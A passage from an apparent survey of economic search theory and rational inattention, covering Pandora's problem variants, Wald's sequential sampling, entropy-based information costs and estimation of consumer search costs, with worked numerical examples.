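Thresholds fell in both versions, but more steeply when the distribution was unknown. They declined in about half of the searches with a known distribution and about 70 per cent of those with an unknown one. Fatigue probably explains part of the decline, since subjects also lowered their thresholds as they spent more time on a search, and the version with the unknown distribution was more tiring to think about. Subjects' reactions to the draws are better evidence of learning. A low draw made them more likely to lower the threshold when they didn't know the distribution, but had no significant effect when they did.

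Subjects' initial thresholds matched the theory less closely. Most were well below the optimum in both versions, and most searches ended in fewer than five draws. When the distribution was unknown, some subjects lowered their initial threshold because the problem seemed harder. Others, who tended to be better with numbers, set it so high that almost no draw could meet it, and kept it there for two or three draws. One described the strategy as "Chose high until enough draws were done to see a distribution".

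That strategy is not optimal, because the chance of an immediate improvement should justify each draw, and the threshold should change after every draw. But Casner found that the strategy performed well, and it is far easier to follow than the optimal rule. A computer took nearly an hour to calculate the optimal thresholds for the draws that subjects saw.

### Searching without probabilities

Some agents have no probabilities they trust, even about which distributions are possible. In *Pandora's Box Reopened*, Auster and Che (2026) assume that such an agent minimizes its largest possible regret. *Regret* is the difference between what someone who already knew every payoff would earn and what the agent earns. An agent that instead planned for the lowest possible payoff would never search, because in the worst case every option is worthless.

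Suppose a single option contains either a prize of 100 or nothing, and costs 20 to inspect. An agent who always inspects it has a regret of 20 if it is empty, and one who never inspects it has a regret of 80 if the prize is there. Inspecting with probability 0.8 makes the expected regret 16 in both cases, which is the lowest possible worst case. In general, the agent minimizes worst-case expected regret by inspecting with probability 1 − c/R, where c is the search cost and R the prize.

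With several options, Auster and Che prove that there is always a worst case with at most one prize. The agent can then err by searching when there is no prize, by not searching when there is one, or by inspecting the wrong options first. If all options cost the same to inspect, the agent should either inspect nothing or search in random order until it finds a prize or runs out of options. The table below applies their definitions to a prize of 100 and a search cost of 20. Its last two columns assume that each option in fact has an independent 25 per cent chance of containing a prize.

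| Number of options | Probability of starting to search | Largest expected regret | Chance of ending up with a prize | The same, for an agent who knows the 25 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 16 | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 73% | 29 | 32% | 44% |
| 4 | 62% | 49 | 42% | 68% |
| 6 | 53% | 64 | 44% | 82% |
| 8 | 47% | 75 | 42% | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 80 | 0% | 94% |

With ten options, finding a single prize by searching at random would take 5.5 inspections and cost 110 on average, which is more than the prize is worth. If the agent has no idea which option contains the prize, it therefore doesn't start searching, even if it is certain that one of them does.

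When search costs differ, the agent's search order depends partly on them. If one option costs much less to inspect than the next, the agent inspects it first and then decides at random whether to continue. Options with similar costs form a block. At each block, the agent either stops or inspects the options in random order until it finds a prize or has inspected them all. Auster and Che suggest that an online shop could encourage search by recommending where to start.

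Auster and Che offer this as an explanation of *choice overload*, in which people become less likely to choose anything as the number of options grows. In one field experiment, shoppers were less likely to buy jam from a display of 24 varieties than from one of 6. The standard model cannot produce this effect, because its agent can ignore added options. But the jam result doesn't show that fear of regret is responsible. They cite rival explanations, including one in which an agent learns about an unknown distribution as it searches.

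### Inspecting in stages

One reservation value per stage still gives the best policy when each option has only one possible next step, as with the pilot study for omega. A single number isn't enough when the agent can choose how to inspect. Suppose an option is equally likely to pay 40 or 100, and the agent must open it, at a cost of 20, before taking it. The agent can also peek at the payoff first for 5. If the agent has no alternative, it should open the option at once, which nets 50 on average, because it would take the option whatever the peek showed. But if it has an alternative worth 40, it should peek first and open the option only if the payoff is 100. This nets 55 on average, compared with 50 for opening at once. Peeking first is better than opening at once whenever the alternative is worth more than 30, so the agent can't choose between the two methods without considering its other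 options.

Chawla, Christou and colleagues (2024), in *Combinatorial Selection with Costly Information*, measure how much an agent loses by settling on a method anyway. Their agent decides in advance how it will inspect each option, which turns every option into one with a single possible next step, and then uses the reservation values. This extends the committing policies described earlier for optional inspection. For an agent minimising its total cost, they prove that the best policy of this kind costs at most

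- √2, or about 1.41, times the optimum when the agent can peek first
- twice the optimum when each option consists of several parts that need separate inspections, such as the stretches of road that make up a route

When a problem mixes options that allow peeking, options that come in parts and ordinary options, the total cost is still at most twice the optimum. In a harder version, the agent can never see a payoff exactly and can only pay to learn whether it is above a level the agent chooses. The guarantee then weakens as the problem grows, but only logarithmically.

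Beyhaghi and Cai describe a similar result by Ali Aouad and others for agents who maximise their payoff. When the agent can start by opening each option either fully or partly, the best committing policy earns at least 63 per cent of the optimum. Beyhaghi and Cai also describe a model in which evidence arrives continuously and the agent can take an option at any point. The best policy in that model can be complicated even with two options and a sure alternative.

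### Fixed orders and shared costs

Sometimes the agent can inspect one option only after another. Suppose a basic study costs 10 and has no value itself, but allows a trial that costs another 10 and has a 50 per cent chance of paying 100. On its own, the study has a reservation value of −10. Including the trial, the reservation value z satisfies (100 − z)/2 = 20, so z is 60. Beyhaghi and Cai report that this approach is optimal whenever the constraints form a tree, where each option has at most one other immediately before it. If an option can be reached in several ways, even guaranteeing a small fixed fraction of the optimum is NP-hard.

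Costs can also depend on which inspections the agent combines. Suppose a student is considering two schools in the same city, each with a 30 per cent chance of being worth 100 and otherwise worth nothing. Visiting one costs 30, and visiting the other on the same trip costs 5 more. A third school, elsewhere, has a 40 per cent chance of being worth 100 and costs 35 to visit. Taken separately, the third school has a reservation value of 12.5 and the other two have reservation values of 0. But the student nets about 20 on average by starting with the two schools in the same city, compared with 15.5 by starting with the third.

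According to Beyhaghi and Cai, the agent can still fix the best order in advance if inspecting some options never raises the cost of inspecting another. But finding a nearly optimal plan may require checking the costs of exponentially many combinations of options. Under looser conditions on the costs, the best order can depend on what the agent finds.

### Budgets and deadlines

A limit on the number of inspections can change which option to inspect first, as in the earlier example with one permitted visit. A limit on total time adds another difficulty when the time each option takes is uncertain. *Pandora's Knapsack via Simple Policies* (Barak, Berlin and colleagues, 2025) considers someone with a day to complete as many jobs as possible. Each job has a known value and takes effort, but the person learns how long it takes only by doing it. Unlike in the standard model, the values of all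 completed jobs add up. A job that overruns the day takes effort but adds no value.

If the jobs took no effort, a fixed list made in the morning would earn at least a constant fraction of the best possible result. When they do take effort, it may not, and the risk is greatest for jobs whose value barely exceeds the effort. A job worth 101 that takes effort worth 100 gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 100 if it overruns. Being free to stop early, which is all that Pandora's rule needs, reduces the problem, but the best possible result can still exceed what a fixed list with early stopping earns by a factor that grows with the square root of the ratio of effort to net gain. That ratio is 100 for this job.

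Barak and colleagues show that the person also needs to be able to skip jobs. Their policy follows a fixed list but sets a minimum remaining time for each job, and skips the job if less time is left. Suppose the list is a report, a long experiment and a short letter. If the report takes most of the day, the person skips the experiment and writes the letter. This policy earns at least a constant fraction of the optimum, however small the net gain from each job.

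Deadlines create a different problem, because inspecting one option can mean losing another. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly Pandora's rule can do. The following numbers fit their example, with one inspection per round.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 100 with probability 0.01, otherwise 1 | 100 with probability 0.01, otherwise 0 |
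| Search cost | 0.99 | 0.9899 |
| Last round for inspection | 1 | 2 |
| Reservation value | 1 | 1.01 |
| Expected payoff minus search cost | 1 | 0.0101 |

An agent following Pandora's rule starts with option 2 because that option has a slightly higher reservation value. By the next round, option 1 is no longer available, so the agent earns 0.0101 on average instead of at least 1. Without deadlines, starting with option 2 would be harmless, because the agent could still try option 1 next.

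Qin and colleagues prove that a simple policy earns at least half of the optimum, improving on an earlier guarantee of about a quarter. The agent chooses a threshold and a set of options that it can inspect before their deadlines. It inspects them in order of deadline and takes the first payoff above the threshold.

The proof uses each option's capped value, which is the smaller of its payoff and its reservation value. An option's surplus is the expected amount by which its capped value exceeds a number t. No policy can earn more than t plus the total surplus of the options it inspects. The agent sets t so that the largest total surplus of any set, W, equals t, and picks the set that attains it. The optimum is then at most t + W, which is 2t.

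The simple policy earns at least t on average. Let p be the probability that some option in the set is worth more than t. The policy gains t in those cases, which contributes pt to its expected result. It also gains the surplus of each option it reaches, and reaches each one with probability at least 1 − p. Its expected result is therefore at least pt + (1 − p)W, which equals t.

This policy must accept or reject each option immediately, and no policy with that restriction can guarantee more than half of what an agent with recall could earn. Suppose two options are free to inspect, but only in a fixed order. The first is worth 1 for certain, and the second pays 100 with probability 0.01. An agent with recall averages 1.99 by inspecting both and keeping the better one. An agent who must decide immediately averages only 1, whether it takes the sure payoff or rejects it for a chance at the 100.

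Fixing the order in advance also lowers the expected payoff when there is a deadline, even for an agent with recall. Suppose the agent has time for 100 free inspections. Some options have a 2 per cent chance of paying 1, and others have a 0.0065 per cent chance of paying 100. The agent should start with the options that might pay 1, since their average payoff is about three times as high. Once it finds a 1, finding another adds nothing, so it should spend the remaining time on the options that might pay 100. An agent with a fixed order has to guess beforehand when to switch. Qin and colleagues use a larger version of this example to prove that no fixed order can guarantee more than 77.8 per cent of the optimum.

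## Rational inattention and the choice of how much to learn

Most of the models so far let the agent decide which options to inspect, but not how thoroughly. An employer can interview a candidate for ten minutes or a whole day, and will still have some doubt afterwards. Two theories deal with the choice of how much to learn. In *sequential sampling*, noisy evidence arrives bit by bit and the agent decides when to stop. In *rational inattention*, the agent can choose any signal, at a cost that depends on how informative the signal is.

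Much of this section uses the example of a choice between an option that is equally likely to be good, and pay 1, or bad, and pay −1, and an alternative that pays a sure 0. An agent who learns nothing gets 0 on average whichever it chooses. An agent who learns whether the option is good before choosing gets 0.5 on average, so perfect information is worth 0.5.

### Wald's problem

Wald's statistician decides after each observation whether to continue. Morris and Strack (2019), in *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information*, study a version in continuous time. The agent watches a running total Z, which changes according to

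dZ = θ dt + σ dW

Here θ is 1 if the option is good and −1 if it is bad, dW is random noise, and σ is the size of the noise. The total therefore tends to rise if the option is good and fall if it is bad, but noise can move it the wrong way for a while. Each unit of time spent watching costs c.

Let q be the agent's posterior probability that the option is good. If the agent starts at q = 1/2, then after it has seen a total of Z,

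log(q/(1 − q)) = 2Z/σ²

The left-hand side is the *log odds* that the option is good. If σ is 1, a total of 1 gives log odds of 2, which is a probability of about 88 per cent.

The best policy is to watch until q reaches an upper or lower bound, then take the option at the upper bound or reject it at the lower one. The bounds stay the same over time, because an agent who is 70 per cent sure faces the same problem whether it has been watching for a minute or an hour. A little more evidence can easily change the choice when q is near 1/2, but once q is near 0 or 1, only a long run of contrary evidence could change it, and waiting for one is not worthwhile.

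To find the bounds, suppose the agent stops when it is q̄ sure either way. It then ends up taking the option half the time, for an average payoff of (2q̄ − 1)/2. If the option is good, Z ends at its upper limit with probability q̄ and at its lower limit otherwise. Since Z rises by 1 per unit of time on average, the average time spent watching equals the average final total, which is

(σ²/2)(2q̄ − 1) log(q̄/(1 − q̄))

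By symmetry, the average time is the same if the option is bad. The agent chooses q̄ to maximise the average payoff minus c times the average time. The table gives the results for σ = 1.

| Cost per unit of time | Lower and upper bounds | Average time watching | Average total cost | Chance of a wrong choice | Average net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.4% and 93.6% | 1.17 | 0.12 | 6.4% | 0.32 |
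| 0.2 | 13.5% and 86.5% | 0.68 | 0.14 | 13.5% | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 24.5% and 75.5% | 0.29 | 0.11 | 24.5% | 0.14 |

A higher cost per unit of time narrows the bounds, so the agent decides sooner and makes more mistakes. Quadrupling this cost cuts the time spent watching to about a quarter, so the total cost stays almost the same.

The prior determines whether the agent watches at all, but it does not move the bounds. An agent who starts 80 per cent sure that the option is good takes it immediately if watching costs 0.4, but watches first if watching costs 0.2. An agent who starts at 50 per cent always watches for at least a moment, because even weak evidence is useful to someone who is indifferent.

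### Paying for any signal

Wald's agent has only one source of evidence. In rational inattention, the agent can also choose what kind of evidence to get. Sims proposed measuring the amount of information by the fall in *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If the possible states have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

with natural logarithms. It is 0.69 for two equally likely states, 0.33 if one state has a probability of 90 per cent, and 0 if the agent is certain. The cost of a signal is

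λ × (entropy of the prior − expected entropy of the posterior)

where λ is the *unit price* of information. The idea comes from communications engineering. As Bloedel and Zhong (2020), in *The Cost of Optimally Acquired Information*, explain, the expected fall in entropy is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no answers needed, on average, to describe the signal in the most efficient code.

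Suppose λ is 0.5 in the example. Learning for certain whether the option is good costs 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.35, for a net payoff of 0.15. The agent can do better with a less reliable signal. If the signal is correct with probability q, a small increase in q raises the expected payoff at a rate of 1 and the cost at a rate of λ log(q/(1 − q)). The two rates are equal when the log odds are 1/λ = 2, so q is about 88 per cent. The agent therefore takes the option 88 per cent of the time when it is good and 12 per cent of the time when it is bad. The expected payoff is 0.381 before the information cost of 0.164, and 0.217 after it.

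With the fixed fee of search theory, the agent inspects the option and learns everything about it whenever the fee is below 0.5. A fee of 0.283 would also leave the agent with 0.217, but the agent would never make a mistake. With the entropy cost, the agent never becomes certain, because removing the last of its doubt would always cost more than the small gain it brings.

The two costs also lead to different behaviour as the sure alternative improves. The next table compares a fee of 0.16 with an entropy cost at a unit price of 0.5.

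| Sure alternative | Chance of taking the option, fixed fee | Chance that it is good if taken, fixed fee | Chance of taking the option, entropy cost | Chance that it is good if taken, entropy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 88% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 100% | 38% | 94% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 100% | 11% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 0% | – | 0% | – |

As the value of the alternative rises, an agent who pays the fee continues to inspect the option fully until the alternative reaches the option's reservation value, 0.68, and then stops inspecting. An agent who pays for reductions in entropy gradually takes the option less often and requires stronger evidence to take it. This agent stops learning when the alternative reaches about 0.66.

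### The choice formula

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, solved the problem for any number of options and any prior. Two signals that lead to the same choice are a waste, since the agent would be paying to tell them apart for nothing. Each signal can therefore be treated as a recommendation to choose one option. If the options' true payoffs are v₁, v₂ and so on, the agent chooses option i with probability

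Pᵢ exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ Pⱼ exp(vⱼ/λ)

where Pᵢ is the overall probability of choosing option i, averaged over everything the payoffs might be. The agent's prior affects the choice through these overall probabilities, and the true payoffs affect it through the exponentials. The higher the unit price λ, the less the true payoffs matter. In the example, both overall probabilities are 1/2, and the formula gives e²/(e² + 1), or 88 per cent, when the option is good.

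If the options all look alike beforehand, the Pᵢ are equal and cancel out, leaving the multinomial logit, perhaps the most common formula for discrete choices in economics. Economists usually derive it by assuming that people misjudge each option by a random amount drawn from a particular distribution. Matějka and McKay find no clear economic or psychological justification for that distribution. In their own derivation, the mistakes result from the cost of information.

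The rational inattention formula also avoids a well-known fault of the logit. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to go by car or by bus, and the bus company adds a second bus identical to the first. The ordinary logit treats the second bus as a new option and lowers the chance of going by car from a half to a third. A rationally inattentive traveller knows the two buses are the same, so the chance of going by car stays at a half.

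Adding an option can make an existing one more popular, which is impossible in any model where people choose the option whose value plus a random term is highest. Suppose a farmer thinks a wet and a dry season are equally likely, and information costs 0.5 per unit.

| Crop | Payoff in a wet season | Payoff in a dry season |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Rice | 1 | 0 |
| Sorghum | −3 | 3 |

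With only wheat and rice available, the farmer plants wheat without learning anything about the season. Adding sorghum makes a mistake about the season very costly, so the farmer learns almost for certain what the season will be. A farmer who knows the season will be wet prefers rice to wheat, so the chance of planting rice rises from zero to about one half, and the farmer never plants wheat.

### Options that are never considered

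The overall probabilities in the formula are themselves part of the solution, and some of them can be zero. The formula does not determine which ones. For example, "always choose option 1" satisfies it in every problem. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2018), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, supplied the missing condition. A plan is optimal only if every option a satisfies

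E[ exp(vₐ/λ) / Σⱼ Pⱼ exp(vⱼ/λ) ] ≤ 1

with equality for every option that the agent sometimes chooses. The ratio compares option a with the agent's present mixture of choices. If its average were above 1, the agent would gain by choosing the option more often. If the average is below 1 even when the agent never chooses the option, the agent should leave it out. The options that the agent sometimes chooses form its *consideration set*.

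In the first example, always taking the sure alternative s is optimal if s is at least λ log E[exp(x/λ)]. The 0.66 above comes from this condition.

Suppose exactly one of three used cars is sound, and the buyer's probabilities that each is the sound one are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. A sound car is worth 1, the others are worth nothing, and information has a unit price of 0.5. The buyer chooses the first car 72 per cent of the time, the second 28 per cent of the time, and never the third, even when it is the sound one. Either of the first two cars, if chosen, has a 79 per cent chance of being sound. Caplin and colleagues show that, in problems of this kind, the buyer considers every car whose prior probability exceeds a cutoff and examines the less promising ones more sceptically, so that all of them are equally likely to be sound if chosen. In this example, the buyer would also consider the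 third car if the unit price fell below about 0.48.

Cheaper information doesn't always bring options in. Suppose ten risky options are each equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, independently of one another, and a safe option is worth 0.55. The set changes as follows:

- At a unit price of 3, the agent takes the safe option without learning anything.
- At a price of 1, it considers only the ten risky options. Learning a little about them is enough to find one that will probably beat 0.55.
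- At a price of 0.05, it considers all eleven. It can now recognise the rare case in which all the risky options are worthless, and takes the safe one.

Caplin and colleagues found that a safe option can stop being chosen as the cost of information falls, then be chosen again as it falls further. When payoffs are correlated, no cutoff of this kind works, because an option that does well in states where the others do badly can be useful. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) derives optimality conditions for a much larger family of information costs.

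These results assume that the agent knows what each option is and is uncertain only about the state of the world. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, separates these two kinds of uncertainty. Someone buying health insurance may not know what each plan covers or which health problems they will have. If learning what the plans cover also takes effort, the buyer sometimes chooses each plan, even one that is worse than another in all circumstances. The buyer chooses the worse plan by mistake, because ruling it out completely would take too much effort. Engh concludes that a comparison website should show a plan more prominently if people choose it more often than they come across it, which saves buyers the effort of finding it.

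### Sampling as an upfront charge

In Wald's model, an agent incurs the cost of information gradually, while in Sims's model, the agent incurs the cost of a signal all at once. Morris and Strack proved that the models are equivalent when there are two states.

Any stopping rule leads to some distribution of posteriors. An agent who stops at 12 or 88 per cent, for instance, ends at each bound half the time. Morris and Strack show that a stopping rule exists for every distribution that averages to the prior. They also show that all stopping rules leading to the same distribution cost the same on average. In Wald's problem, where c is constant, this cost is

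(cσ²/2) × (E[L(q)] − L(p₀))

where p₀ is the prior and

L(q) = q log(q/(1 − q)) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/q)

L(q) is the average log odds in favour of the true state, calculated under the posterior q. Wald's agent therefore behaves exactly like one who can choose any distribution of posteriors in advance and pays for the expected change in L.

The equivalence also works in the other direction. Suppose the upfront cost is the expected increase in some function ψ of the posterior. While the agent is sampling, the variance of its posterior grows at a rate of 4[q(1 − q)]²/σ², and the expected value of ψ grows at half this rate multiplied by the second derivative ψ″(q). For the two costs to match, sampling at q must therefore cost

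c(q) = 2[q(1 − q)]² ψ″(q)/σ²

per unit of time. For the entropy cost, ψ is −λH and its second derivative is λ/(q(1 − q)), so

c(q) = 2λq(1 − q)/σ²

An entropy cost is thus the same as a sampling cost proportional to q(1 − q), which is highest when the agent is most uncertain and falls towards zero as it becomes sure. With σ equal to 1 and λ equal to 0.5, sampling costs 0.25 per unit of time at even odds and 0.10 at 88 per cent. With this cost, the agent stops sampling when its belief reaches 12 or 88 per cent. Its average total cost is 0.164, the same as for the upfront signal.

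### The price of certainty

The two costs differ most when the agent is nearly sure. This table shows each cost of going from even odds to a given level of confidence in either state, when c = σ = λ = 1.

| Confidence reached | Wald's cost | Entropy cost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.368 |
| 99% | 2.25 | 0.637 |
| 99.9% | 3.45 | 0.685 |
| 99.99% | 4.60 | 0.692 |
| Certainty | Infinite | 0.693 |

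Cutting the chance of error to a tenth of its current value adds about 2.3 to the log odds, which takes roughly another 1.15 units of time. In Wald's model, sampling has a constant cost per unit of time, so every tenfold reduction in error costs about the same, and certainty would have an infinite cost because it requires infinitely many reductions. With an entropy cost, the cost of sampling also falls to about a tenth with each reduction, so the total cost of reaching certainty is finite.

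Whether the agent learns the state with certainty depends on how much that knowledge is worth. Morris and Strack consider someone who divides a fixed amount of consumption between two possible states and whose utility is the logarithm of the amount they assigned to the true state. Reducing entropy by one unit then raises expected utility by one unit, so this person learns the state with certainty if the price per unit of entropy reduction is below 1 and learns nothing if it is above 1. With Wald's cost, they would never learn the state with certainty, however low the price.

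The difference also affects ordinary choices when the stakes are high. In the example where the option pays 1 or −1, a Wald agent with a sampling cost of 0.178 makes the same choices as the agent with an entropy price of 0.5, and both are wrong 12 per cent of the time. If the payoffs become 10 and −10, the Wald agent's error rate falls to about 1 per cent and the other agent's to about two in a billion.

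Morris and Strack accept that a price of information that falls as certainty grows may describe mental effort, but think it "seems less natural in situations of physical information acquisition". A laboratory, for example, pays the same for its next test whether it is 99 per cent sure of the answer or has no idea. The choice of cost function can also affect later results. In *Coarse Screening* (2026), a seller can investigate a buyer's claims before setting the terms of a trade. The seller's cost of ruling out a possibility completely is infinite if it comes from sampling, but finite if it is based on entropy.

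Another weakness of the entropy cost, when there are more than two states, is that it depends only on the states' probabilities and not on how similar the states are. *Rational Inattention and Sequential Information Sampling* (Hébert and Woodford, 2017) discusses an experiment in which people see 100 red and blue balls and say which colour is more common. The payment for a right answer is the same whether there are 51 red balls or 98, so under the entropy theory people should be right equally often in both cases, but they do much better with 98. Hébert and Woodford propose a family of costs that make similar states harder to tell apart.

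Wald's model already has this property. If the running total drifts at a different speed in each state, the cost of distinguishing two states is inversely proportional to the square of the difference in their speeds, so halving the difference quadruples the cost. But when there are many states, a single source of evidence cannot produce every distribution of posteriors, so the agent no longer has the free choice of signals that rational inattention assumes.

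In practice, a producer of information may also be unable to stop at exactly the right amount. *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (2026) considers a product-testing laboratory that pays a fixed cost per observation and must supply evidence of a given quality. Because evidence accumulates at random, the laboratory may need more observations than evidence of that quality requires on average. The paper therefore focuses on the cost per unit when the laboratory produces in bulk.

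### Gradual evidence and sudden news

In Wald's problem, the agent's confidence drifts up and down as small pieces of evidence arrive. An agent who can design its own evidence might prefer to wait for a single decisive piece of news. *Optimal Dynamic Information Acquisition* (Zhong, 2019) examines which is better when the agent discounts later payoffs and the cost of learning rises more than proportionally with its speed.

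The best strategy is almost always to wait for sudden news. The agent looks for a rare signal that would confirm what it already thinks most likely and justify acting immediately. As long as no signal arrives, the agent becomes less sure and looks for stronger but rarer signals. In Zhong's example, a firm choosing between technologies gives the most promising one a test that is hard to pass. The firm adopts the technology if it passes, and otherwise becomes more doubtful and makes the next test harder.

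This is because discounting makes the agent like risk about timing. Suppose a payoff loses half its value with each year of delay. Receiving 1 after exactly one year is worth 0.5 now, but an equal chance of receiving it immediately or after two years is worth (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. Gathering evidence gradually makes the timing more predictable, so the agent prefers to wait for decisive news, which offers the best chance of a very early decision at the risk of a very late one.

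Zhong finds that the advantage disappears when the agent does not discount and instead bears the same fixed cost for each unit of delay, because all ways of learning are then equally fast on average. If the cost of learning rises no more than proportionally with its speed, an agent who discounts learns everything it wants at the start.

In *Rational Inattention when Decisions Take Time*, Hébert and Woodford (2019) doubt that discounting matters much for decisions that take seconds or minutes. In their model, delay has a fixed cost per unit of time, and the agent learns gradually if small changes in its beliefs are less costly than large jumps. Under some further conditions, the agent makes the same choices as one who acquires a single signal upfront, whether learning is gradual or sudden. They also find that if the cost of gradual learning is low enough, the jumps that discounting produces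 shrink as discounting disappears.

An observer therefore can't tell from choices alone which kind of learning is taking place, but can tell from how long the agent takes to decide. In the earlier example with payoffs of 1, −1 and 0, an agent who discounts very slightly and learns through sudden news looks for news that raises its expected payoff, which here is news that the option is good. It accepts the option as soon as that news arrives, or rejects it after hearing nothing for long enough.

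Now suppose the agent receives a bonus of 1 whenever the option is bad, regardless of its choice. The bonus does not affect which choice is better, so the agent is right as often as before. But news that the option is bad is now welcome too, and the agent may reject the option as suddenly as it used to accept it. Hébert and Woodford show that if the agent learns gradually, such a bonus changes neither the choices nor the time they take.

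### Splitting learning into steps

An agent who can learn in steps will acquire a signal through the series of steps with the lowest average cost. Bloedel and Zhong (2025), in *The Cost of Optimally Acquired Information*, use this idea to decide which cost functions make sense. They start with the direct cost of each step and define a signal's indirect cost as the lowest average cost of producing it through any series of steps. A cost function can arise as an indirect cost exactly when it is "sequential learning-proof", meaning that splitting a signal into steps never lowers its average cost.

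A flat fee for every signal, however weak, fails the test. Suppose the fee is 0.2 and the agent wants a signal that reveals everything one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The agent can get the same information at an average cost of 0.02 by drawing a random number and buying full information one time in ten. The fee in the standard search model avoids this problem because only one signal is for sale.

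Costs that don't depend on the prior generally fail as well. Suppose a good consignment of light bulbs has no faulty bulbs, half the bulbs in a bad one are faulty, and each test costs 1. Testing five bulbs at once costs 5 whatever the buyer believes. Testing up to five bulbs one at a time gives the same information, but the buyer can stop at the first faulty bulb because it proves that the consignment is bad. This costs 5 if the consignment is good and 1.94 on average if it is bad, so the expected cost is 4.69 for a buyer who is 90 per cent sure that the consignment is good and 2.24 for one who is 90 per cent sure that it is bad.

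This answers a common criticism of rational inattention, that the cost of a physical test should not depend on the tester's beliefs. Each test has a fixed cost here, but the expected number of tests still depends on the prior.

In the 2020 version, Bloedel and Zhong showed that, under mild smoothness conditions, the costs that cannot be lowered by splitting a signal into steps are those that equal the expected fall in a fixed measure of uncertainty. Economists call these costs "uniformly posterior separable", and they include the entropy cost and Wald's cost. With such a cost, every way of splitting a signal costs the same, because the expected falls in uncertainty at each step add up to the same total. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes that the total cost of two signals can depend on their order if the measure of uncertainty itself changes with the prior.

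Many functions pass the test, so choosing among them requires further assumptions. Suppose the agent runs two separate tests of the same option, each of which is right 80 per cent of the time. If the odds start even and c, σ and λ all equal 1, one test costs 0.416 and two cost 0.832 under Wald's cost, compared with 0.193 and 0.319 under the entropy cost. Bloedel and Zhong argued in 2020 that a generalised form of Wald's cost is the ideal for producing new information, such as running a clinical trial, where a second trial costs as much as the first.

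They argued that entropy is the ideal cost function for processing information that already exists, such as reading a report on the trial. A reader who wants to know only whether a politician is right-wing can ignore the difference between left and centre, and the entropy cost does not depend on that difference. No single function has both properties except in special cases, so a researcher has to decide which matters more. The 2025 version proposes two new cost functions meant to balance such trade-offs.

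### Search fees and information costs

In both search theory and rational inattention, the agent weighs the expected improvement in its choice against the cost of learning, and acquires no information that could not change the choice. In both, the agent also favours options with a small chance of a very high payoff when the cost of learning is low. Search theory's agent ranks options by reservation value. Caplin and colleagues show that, if payoffs are independent, a rationally inattentive agent ranks them by the average of exp(x/λ).

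Entropy scores and search theory rank Weitzman's two technologies, the dependable alpha and the long shot omega, in similar ways. Converted into sure payoffs, the entropy scores are 82 for alpha and 161 for omega when the unit price of information is 50, but 78 for alpha and 58 for omega when it is 500. In search theory, alpha also ranks above omega once omega's search cost exceeds 34.

The agent uses reservation values to decide which option to inspect first, but entropy scores determine only which options to consider, because the total cost of information is the same whatever the order of learning. If people consistently inspect options in a particular order, that is a reason to prefer search theory or to add a cost of delay to rational inattention.

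The theories also predict different mistakes. In the standard search model, an agent may miss a better option that it never inspected, but it always chooses the best of those it inspected. Higher stakes can lead it to inspect more options, but not to judge any of them more accurately. A rationally inattentive agent sometimes chooses a bad option even after examining it, but does so less often when more is at stake.

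Which theory fits better depends partly on the options. Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 1*, notes that in models of search and consideration sets, people either understand an option fully or learn nothing about it. He thinks this suits choices among many simple alternatives, such as the sums in the experiment on satisficing, but not choices among a few complicated ones. In his example, a screen shows either 47 or 53 red dots, and one action pays 20 if there are 47 while the other pays 10 if there are 53. People can easily see both actions but have difficulty telling the two screens apart.

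Many real decisions involve both kinds of cost. An investor has to set aside an afternoon to review a portfolio, and then decide how closely to study it. If the agent in the first example had to pay a fee of 0.1 before buying any signal at a unit price of 0.5, it would still buy the signal that is right 88 per cent of the time. If the fee were above 0.217, it would buy nothing. The unit price affects both whether the agent learns and how much, while the fee affects only whether it learns.

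*When and what to learn in a changing world* (Barilla, 2025) combines the two costs for an agent whose information gradually goes out of date. In the long run, the agent either stops learning or updates its beliefs at regular intervals, each time restoring its confidence to one of two fixed levels. Which of these happens can depend on how well informed the agent is at the start. A badly informed investor may never find learning worthwhile and so buy only a safe asset, while a well-informed one in the same market keeps paying for updates and earns more from risky assets. This trap disappears if the fixed fee is negligible.

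## Inferring search costs from what people inspect

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets a fee for each inspection, but nobody records how much time and effort a shopper spends comparing websites. Researchers therefore estimate the shopper's search cost by finding the value at which the observed search would have been optimal. This estimate also includes the effect of anything else that kept people from looking further, such as pessimism or not knowing that an option existed.

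Suppose a shopper finds a coat worth 70 to them and buys it without visiting a second shop. The second shop's coat is worth 100 with probability p and otherwise nothing, and a visit costs c, so that shop's reservation value is 100 − c/p. This is 60 both for an optimist who thinks p is 0.5 and has a visit cost of 20, and for a pessimist who thinks p is 0.1 and has a visit cost of 4. Both buy a first coat worth 70 and visit the second shop after finding one worth 50. However many of these choices a researcher observes, they can infer only the ratio c/p.

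A known change in the search cost distinguishes the optimist from the pessimist. If the second shop starts charging 2 for parking, the optimist's reservation value falls to 56 and the pessimist's to 40. Each value falls by 2/p, so we can calculate p from the drop and then use p to calculate c.

The researcher could instead record how often the second shop has a good coat and assume that shoppers know this frequency. Most field studies make this assumption, known as *rational expectations*. If the true frequency is one half, the researcher will estimate a cost of 20 for both shoppers, which is five times too high for the pessimist. Comparing markets can also help. In *Semi-Nonparametric Estimation of Consumer Search Costs*, Moraga-González, Sándor and Wildenbeest combine data from markets where searching works the same way but buyers' valuations and firms' costs differ.

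### Turning Pandora's rule into inequalities

Ursu, Seiler and Honka (2023), in *The Sequential Search Model*, explain how to estimate search costs from browsing records. They write a product's payoff as u = δ + ε, where the shopper knows δ beforehand and learns ε by inspecting the product. If ε has the same distribution for every product, the reservation value is z = δ + g(c), where g(c) falls as the search cost c rises.

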